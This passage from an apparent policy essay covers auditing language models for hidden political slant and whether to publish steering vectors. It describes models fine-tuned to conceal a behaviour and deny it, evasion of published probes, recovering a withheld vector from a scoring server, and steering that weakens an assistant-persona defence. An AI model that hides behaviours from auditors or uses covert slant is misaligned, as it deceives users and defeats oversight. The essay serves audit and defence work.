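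The size of the difference between two models' activations doesn't measure slant. In *The Neutral Mask*, the base and aligned models shared only 18 of their 64 active features on an average prompt, and the aligned model was more balanced. A change would be suspicious if it appeared on political prompts but not on comparable neutral ones, and moved the answers towards one side.

Steering can also help an auditor by making a model answer questions more honestly. AuditBench is a benchmark of models that researchers have fine-tuned to carry a hidden behaviour and not admit it when asked. An AI investigator tries to identify the behaviour. In 2026 experiments on versions of Llama 3.3 70B, steering the model towards honesty raised the investigator's success rate from about 40% to about 85%.

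The quality of the vector made a big difference. The benchmark's original honesty-steering tool had reached only 35% to 39% on the same models, slightly worse than no steering. The new vector came from the ordinary version of the model, before the fine-tuning that added the hidden behaviour. An auditor could therefore try to extract one from a public original and use it on a company's modified copy, but the researchers gave only about a 60% chance that such vectors survive realistic amounts of fine-tuning.

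Honesty steering may also be less useful against a slant that someone adds while the model runs, because the hidden behaviours in AuditBench are in the models' weights. Even for slant in the weights, a confession is only a lead. The auditor should put the same questions to an unmodified model under the same steering to check whether it also produces a confession.

Matched-pair tests of the model's answers directly measure the slant of 1.0 in the worked example, whichever direction it comes from. But they measure it only for the topics and users they cover, so internal readings are most useful for suggesting what to test next. For example, if a probe gives unusual readings on questions about one country's elections, the auditor can write more prompts about those elections.

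Checking activations covers only the copy of the model that the auditor inspects. To test whether the public gets the same model, the auditor can run that copy with the declared system prompt and settings, ask it and the live product the same questions, and compare the answers.

Suppose, as in Camargo's example, that the inspected copy calls a regulation a "safeguard" half the time and the product does so 70% of the time. About 90 answers from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the product says "safeguard" only 55% of the time, the same chance would require about 1,560 answers from each. An auditor could collect that many for a few questions but not for every political topic.

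A mismatch doesn't prove slant, because web search, safety filters or an unannounced update could also cause it. To find the cause, the auditor needs access to the servers and a list of every component that changes prompts, activations or word probabilities before an answer reaches the user. Ideally, the auditor reads activations on those servers while they handle test questions, because that is the system people use.

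## Deciding what to publish about a located direction

Kim and colleagues published almost everything. Their paper lists the ten most predictive attention heads in each of three models and gives the range of steering strengths that keep the text readable, and anyone can download their code and data. They knew that malicious actors or AI product providers might misuse the work. In their ethics statement, they assign ethical responsibility to end users and the organisations that deploy the models, call for safeguards, and argue that openness lets researchers monitor the technology.

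The decision was probably right, but the reasons they gave for it are not the best ones.

### Testing the reasons for openness

The claim about responsibility is the weakest. Covert slant deceives end users, who can't be responsible for a vector they have no way of seeing. Deployers are to blame if they secretly slant a chatbot, but the statement lists product providers as possible misusers, so it relies on potential misusers to prevent misuse. Blaming misusers also doesn't settle what researchers should do when they can foresee the misuse.

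Researchers can build some safeguards themselves. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), which steers models along moral values, recommends that any released steering code come with clear documentation, cautious default settings and scripts that check for side effects such as changed refusals. Cautious defaults help honest users avoid accidents, though they won't stop anyone who can change the settings.

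The monitoring argument is partly right. Kim and colleagues describe their method as an auditing tool for "users", but most people who use a chatbot can't read its activations. Publishing helps people who have the weights. It also tells everyone else what a provider can do, so a buyer or lawmaker knows to ask about changes to activations as well as system prompts. That second benefit is large, but it requires publishing only the finding, not a list of attention heads.

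Replication is a better reason for releasing the rest. Nourji's repeat of the experiment showed how much the probes rely on famous names, and Zhang's showed that the effect of steering can reverse from one model to the next. An auditor with only the original paper would have known neither. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues describe a case in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found both partly right but impossible to compare, because their methods differed. Summaries of results are not enough to resolve such a conflict.

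Work on a different direction shows that replication can help both defenders and attackers. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction linked to a model's default persona as a helpful assistant. One proposed defence, activation capping, intervenes when a reading along this axis crosses a threshold. Within a year, another team built axes for other languages and found a serious fault in this defence. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that a threshold set on English text would trigger on the model's ordinary state in all thirty of the other languages tested. It also reports that steering against a language's own axis produced more harmful help than steering against the English one, which is useful to an attacker.

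Kim and colleagues also mention a risk that comes from reading a model's activations rather than steering them. Someone without control over a chatbot could run people's social media posts through a model and use the probe to sort the writers by politics without their consent. Other text classifiers can do this too, so publishing a probe adds little risk, but a team that thinks only about steering would miss the problem.

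### Whether publication favours attack or defence

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, compare how much a publication helps people who want to cause harm with how much it helps people who want to prevent it. How much it helps either group depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. For defenders, it also depends on whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to spread.

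Suppose a political consultancy has two engineers who can run an open-weight model and follow instructions from a code repository, but would not have thought of probing attention heads. They gain more from a publication than a large AI company, which could find the direction itself, or a campaign volunteer, who couldn't use it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of ability a "Goldilocks zone". The zone shifts from the most capable groups toward less capable ones when a team releases working code rather than just a new insight.

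Even the consultancy gains little, though, because it could already slant a chatbot with a hidden prompt, and the vector mainly adds secrecy. The knowledge is also easy to get. Gurgurov and colleagues used a simpler method than Kim and colleagues, and they describe the two studies as almost concurrent. Hu and colleagues later built political vectors for eight open models and released their code. Their linear probes averaged at least 91% accuracy in every model, including two with a billion parameters.

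Shevlane and Dafoe reject one popular version of this argument, that a team may as well publish because another team soon will. If everyone reasoned that way, nobody would hold anything back, so they tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This seems right as a rule, but two academic groups still found political steering at about the same time, which is evidence that other people with similar skills could find it too, including people with worse intentions.

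The benefit to defenders is harder to assess. In computer security, researchers usually publish a software flaw after giving the vendor time to fix it, which works because a fix often takes only weeks and spreads through automatic updates. Political directions have no such fix, because a model has to represent politics to discuss it, removing one direction does not make the model neutral, and nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

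Shevlane and Dafoe's example of master-key locks is a closer match. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. Owners would have had to replace their locks, which was expensive, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Defences against covert slant are similarly slow and costly. They consist of disclosure rules, contracts and audits, and someone has to persuade institutions to adopt them.

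Those institutions will not act on a danger they have never heard of, so the first paper to show political steering was valuable as a warning, but the tenth is much less so. A team repeating the result on another small model should justify publishing by what the work corrects or measures, rather than by its value as a warning.

Publishing a detector can also help people evade it. The University of Washington team that built Grover, a model for generating fake news, filtered out the articles their detector caught. The detector then had more trouble with the remaining articles, unless the team trained it on many new examples. A provider could similarly choose a slant that a published political probe barely detects. This is a reason to keep some probes private, but not to withhold the method for making them, because auditors need it to make new ones.

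Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They consider only security, so the ordinary scientific benefits they leave out could still justify release. They also advise judging a line of research rather than one paper. When OpenAI withheld its GPT-2 model in 2019, some critics called it harmless because its text was hard to control, but researchers soon began to solve that problem. By the same reasoning, Llama 2's age makes its vector safe to publish but is little evidence that the method is safe to publish, because the method also works on newer models.

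### The debate among interpretability researchers

Interpretability researchers have argued about publication for years, mostly out of concern that understanding models helps companies build more powerful ones, rather than concern about covert steering. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) recommend that teams first share work with high potential to help companies in this way with a few trusted people and organisations, and publish the rest widely. They expect a small number of publication decisions to account for most of the impact, so a team can learn little about the risk of a major release from several minor ones that caused no trouble.

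Researchers who were asked about publishing disagreed. Nate Soares ideally wanted a large community whose members share their work freely with each other but not with outsiders. Neel Nanda opposed secrecy and thought that worrying about indirect effects paralyses people, though he considered it worth asking whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities. A commenter quoted a comparison with early cars, which became good because many people used them and made thousands of small changes. On this view, secrecy does little harm if progress depends on one brilliant insight, but a lot if it depends on building tools. Probes are tools, and wider use exposes defects like the faulty threshold in the Assistant Axis work.

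Later replies have not settled the matter. Chan's comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* traces the 2023 post partly to worries about H3, a model design that some people saw as a product of interpretability research. In the same discussion, Chan reported knowing of no advance from interpretability research that had lasted as models grew. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* instead credits the study of attention mechanisms with numerous fundamental improvements. The two disagree partly because the second author counts informal analysis based on intuition and trial and error as interpretability research.

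Chan did not conclude that everything should be public. Useful advances are so rare that each harmless release is weak evidence that publishing is safe, and a single exception could matter a lot. The same caution applies to political directions. A lack of reported misuse is even weaker evidence there, because successful covert slant stays hidden.

Otherwise the two debates differ. A left–right vector does almost nothing to make a model more capable, so the main worry of 2023 mostly doesn't apply. The remaining risk is direct misuse, which depends heavily on which parts of the work a team releases.

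### What each part gives away

A finished project contains at least six things that a team could publish or keep private. The times below are rough estimates that assume a competent programmer working with a small open-weight model.

| Part | Who gains most | Effort to rebuild it from the other parts |
|---|---|---|
| The finding | Lawmakers, buyers, other researchers | None, since any other part gives it away |
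| The method | Skilled teams on both sides, on future models too | Days to weeks |
| The code | People who could run it but not write it | Hours to days, from a full description of the method |
| The vectors | Anyone with a copy of that model | Hours, from the code and labelled texts |
| The strongest settings | Covert operators, and researchers studying side effects | Hours, by trying one strength after another |
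| The audit prompts | Auditors, and providers who want to pass | Impossible to recover exactly, if the auditor kept them private |

If a team publishes its code and labelled texts but withholds the vectors, a misuser can recompute them in an afternoon. Withholding the vectors also makes it harder for anyone to check that their copy matches the one in the paper. The steering settings are nearly as easy to recover. Kim and colleagues looked for the usable range by trying eleven strengths on nine issues, which comes to 99 short essays per model if they generated one for each combination.

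The settings do have a defensive use. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* that an audit should report how far a model's answers can move, whether they move equally far in each direction, and where a stronger push stops having any effect. A team with a steering vector could publish a curve showing this without giving the exact strengths. Auditors would learn how large a slant to look for, but an operator would still have to search for the strengths, though that search is short.

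Bućan and colleagues studied prompts and released all twelve of the political personas they used. Each is a paragraph of 70 to 250 words that replaces the system prompt. Across seven commercial models, the choice of persona accounted for about 88% of the variation in answers on the economic scale and 93% on the social one, while differences between the models accounted for less than 3%. The researchers acknowledge that the first two figures are high partly because they chose personas that spanned the political range. Someone could still use the personas as written to slant a chatbot, even one built on a closed model, where a vector does not work. Releasing them seems reasonable because anyone could write a similar paragraph, and the same standard should apply to a vector that is almost as easy to rebuild.

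Before releasing a vector under a political name, a team should check that the name is accurate. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) compares vectors built for Kantian and utilitarian ethics in three open-weight models. Either vector could replace the other, because both mostly encoded a request to apply *some* ethical framework. A vector labelled "libertarian" might similarly make a model sound more ideological in general. The team can test this by building a vector for a rival position, such as social conservatism, in the same way and checking whether it has the same effect. A false label does little harm if it only wastes a misuser's time, but it could lead an auditor to clear a slanted model.

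For persuasion, the seventh and most expensive part is a set of conversations labelled with how far each person changed their mind. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 of them to train the reward model in their 2025 study, whose code and replication materials are public. If each conversation took a quarter of an hour and participants earned £12 an hour, the rate in the team's later study, rebuilding such a dataset would cost about £170,000 before fees. Steering a small open model costs far less. Withholding the labelled conversations would therefore slow a misuser down more than withholding a vector would.

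The later study, which compared AI with expert human persuaders, took that approach. Hackenburg and colleagues published the analysis code, 24 example transcripts and enough data to reproduce every reported result, including measures computed from the conversations. They kept the other transcripts private under a policy of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Many of those transcripts contain personal data, and someone could train a persuasion model on transcripts labelled with their outcomes. The drawback is that other researchers can check the statistics but can't try a different way of counting claims in the full text.

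### Delay, notice and restricted access

Few teams working on political steering or audits go this far; most release their materials with a warning. *HyperSteer* (2025), which describes a tool that uses a second network to produce steering vectors, names "malicious persuasion" as a possible misuse and calls for audits and human oversight. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) notes that reversing the sign of a safety vector may make a model less safe, and recommends filtering the output.

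Audit materials get similar treatment. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) describes POLI-SHIFT, a test of how models adapt to a user's politics, and says its documentation will list targeted political persuasion as an out-of-scope use. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) acknowledges that its results could help someone choose a model for propaganda, and promises code and data once a journal or conference accepts the paper. Such notices guide honest users but won't deter anyone planning a covert campaign.

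A team that wants more protection than a warning provides can delay release. In the best-known example, OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news, and then released them in stages. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could do the same. The Grover team published its code immediately, gave the larger model to researchers who asked by email, and made it public several months later.

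A delay is useful only if others can't quickly rebuild what the team is withholding and somebody uses the time to prepare a defence. Neither is likely for a left–right vector in a small open model. A six-month delay would help more if the team had found a new way to hide slant from standard audits and auditors needed to replace their tests. The team should then name the people doing that work and set a publication date, because otherwise the delay may continue by default.

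Security researchers' custom of warning the vendor first also suits this case poorly. Meta can't update the copies of Llama that other people have downloaded, and a provider that is secretly steering its own chatbot would use the notice to hide the evidence. Notice makes more sense when the developer can act on it. For example, if a company's public interface let customers load steering vectors, the company could add logging before the weakness became public. A developer about to release a new open-weight model could also test it for the same weakness while it can still withhold the weights.

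Restricting access to vetted auditors keeps more of the benefit, but someone has to choose them. A student who might find the flaw in a probe is unlikely to be on the list, and a provider shouldn't get to pick its own auditors. In the 2023 debate, a researcher who favoured keeping work within a single group admitted they had no good answer for independent researchers or small organisations. The vector could also leak. If 20 groups hold it and each has a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, there is a 33% chance that at least one will.

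The team could instead keep the vector on its own server and let auditors send in text and receive scores. For an open-weight model, this gives only limited protection, because a score is the product h·v and anyone with the weights can compute h for any text. In a model whose activations have two numbers, if h = (2, 1) scores 2 and h = (1, 1) scores 1, then v must be (1, 0). In the same way, exact scores for 4,096 sufficiently varied texts would determine the whole vector in Llama 3.1 8B. Rounding the scores and limiting requests would slow this down, and the server's operators would be able to see who was sending thousands of unusual texts.

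### A partisan direction in an old, small model

Suppose a team finds a left–right direction in Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. The direction passes the steering tests but works in no other model, and the method is already public. Suppose also that publishing the direction leads ten companies, each with 50,000 users, to slant a chatbot built on this model, and that nine of them would otherwise have used a hidden prompt.

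Publication then adds the whole effect of one company's slant. At one percentage point, that is about 500 people at first and 70 after ten months. For the other nine companies, it adds only the extra time before anyone notices the slant. Even these figures probably overstate the vector's effect, because a steered 7-billion-parameter model may argue less well than a chatbot with explicit instructions.

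But publishing gives researchers a model on which they can test probes with few resources, and it gives anyone auditing those ten companies a starting point. The team should publish the finding, method, code, vector and settings, along with results for random vectors and a list of side effects, and withhold only the prompts for audits still in progress. This is close to what Kim and colleagues did, and the low added risk is a much better reason for it than the claim about who bears responsibility.

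The decision depends most on the assumption that the vector works in no other model. Suppose a simple conversion made it work in current open-weight models, and the ten companies had 5 million users each, with everything else unchanged. The one additional company would then shift 50,000 people at first and about 7,000 after ten months. In that case the conversion would be the dangerous part, and the team should withhold it while auditors work out how to detect its use. Testing the vector on two or three newer models before publication would take little time and could prevent a serious mistake.

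### A strong persuasion control for a current model

Nobody has shown that a vector can control persuasiveness, so the second case is hypothetical. Suppose a team finds such a vector in a leading open-weight model and tests it on several thousand people. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, the average AI conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved them by 15.9. Assume that the vector alone produces the same increase, that neither better prompts nor choosing among candidate replies can match it, and that readers notice nothing odd.

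An operator would then get about 1.7 times as much opinion change from each conversation, which matters because few people are willing to talk. The Democratic firm sent 3 million texts to get 35,000 conversations. Without the vector, it would need about 5 million texts to change opinion as much as 3 million would with it. If the vector worked by adding more claims, it might also reduce accuracy. In the study's most persuasive conversations, 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

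Defenders would have little to set against this. Labels that identify a text as AI-written barely reduce its effect, and although a platform could limit the length of messages, an operator with its own website could ignore the limit. Publication would favour attack here, so the team should release much less:

- It should first notify the model's developer and a public body that tests AI systems, giving them a few weeks to check unreleased models for the same control.
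- It should then publish the finding, the size of the effect and the design of the experiment on readers, because voters and lawmakers have a strong claim to know.
- It should withhold the recipe for the vector, the code, the settings and the labelled conversations, and let a small number of auditors run tests on machines that the team controls.
- It should set a date, perhaps six months away, to review the decision.

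Publishing even the finding is risky because other groups learn that a search would succeed. That risk is a reason to leave out the layer and the kind of text that produced the vector, but a poor reason to say nothing about something that could affect elections.

The decision to publish depends on whether a prompt works as well as the vector. If a plain instruction to use more facts also moved opinions by 15.9 points, withholding the code and vector would protect almost nobody, and the team could release them for others to study. The team should still keep the labelled conversations private, because someone could use them to train a different and possibly stronger system. Before deciding on release, the team therefore needs to compare the vector with the best available prompt, using enough readers to detect a difference of a few points.

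A team can make part of this decision before it runs any experiments. Stephen Casper, another of the researchers quoted in the 2023 debate, suggested that work too risky to publish is often better left undone, and Nanda made a similar point. For persuasion, a team can test whether a direction has any effect without searching for the layer, steering strength and training data that maximize it. It can also preregister a release rule, such as withholding the vector if steering beats the best prompt by more than two points. Choosing that threshold fairly will be much harder once the team has a striking result and a conference deadline.
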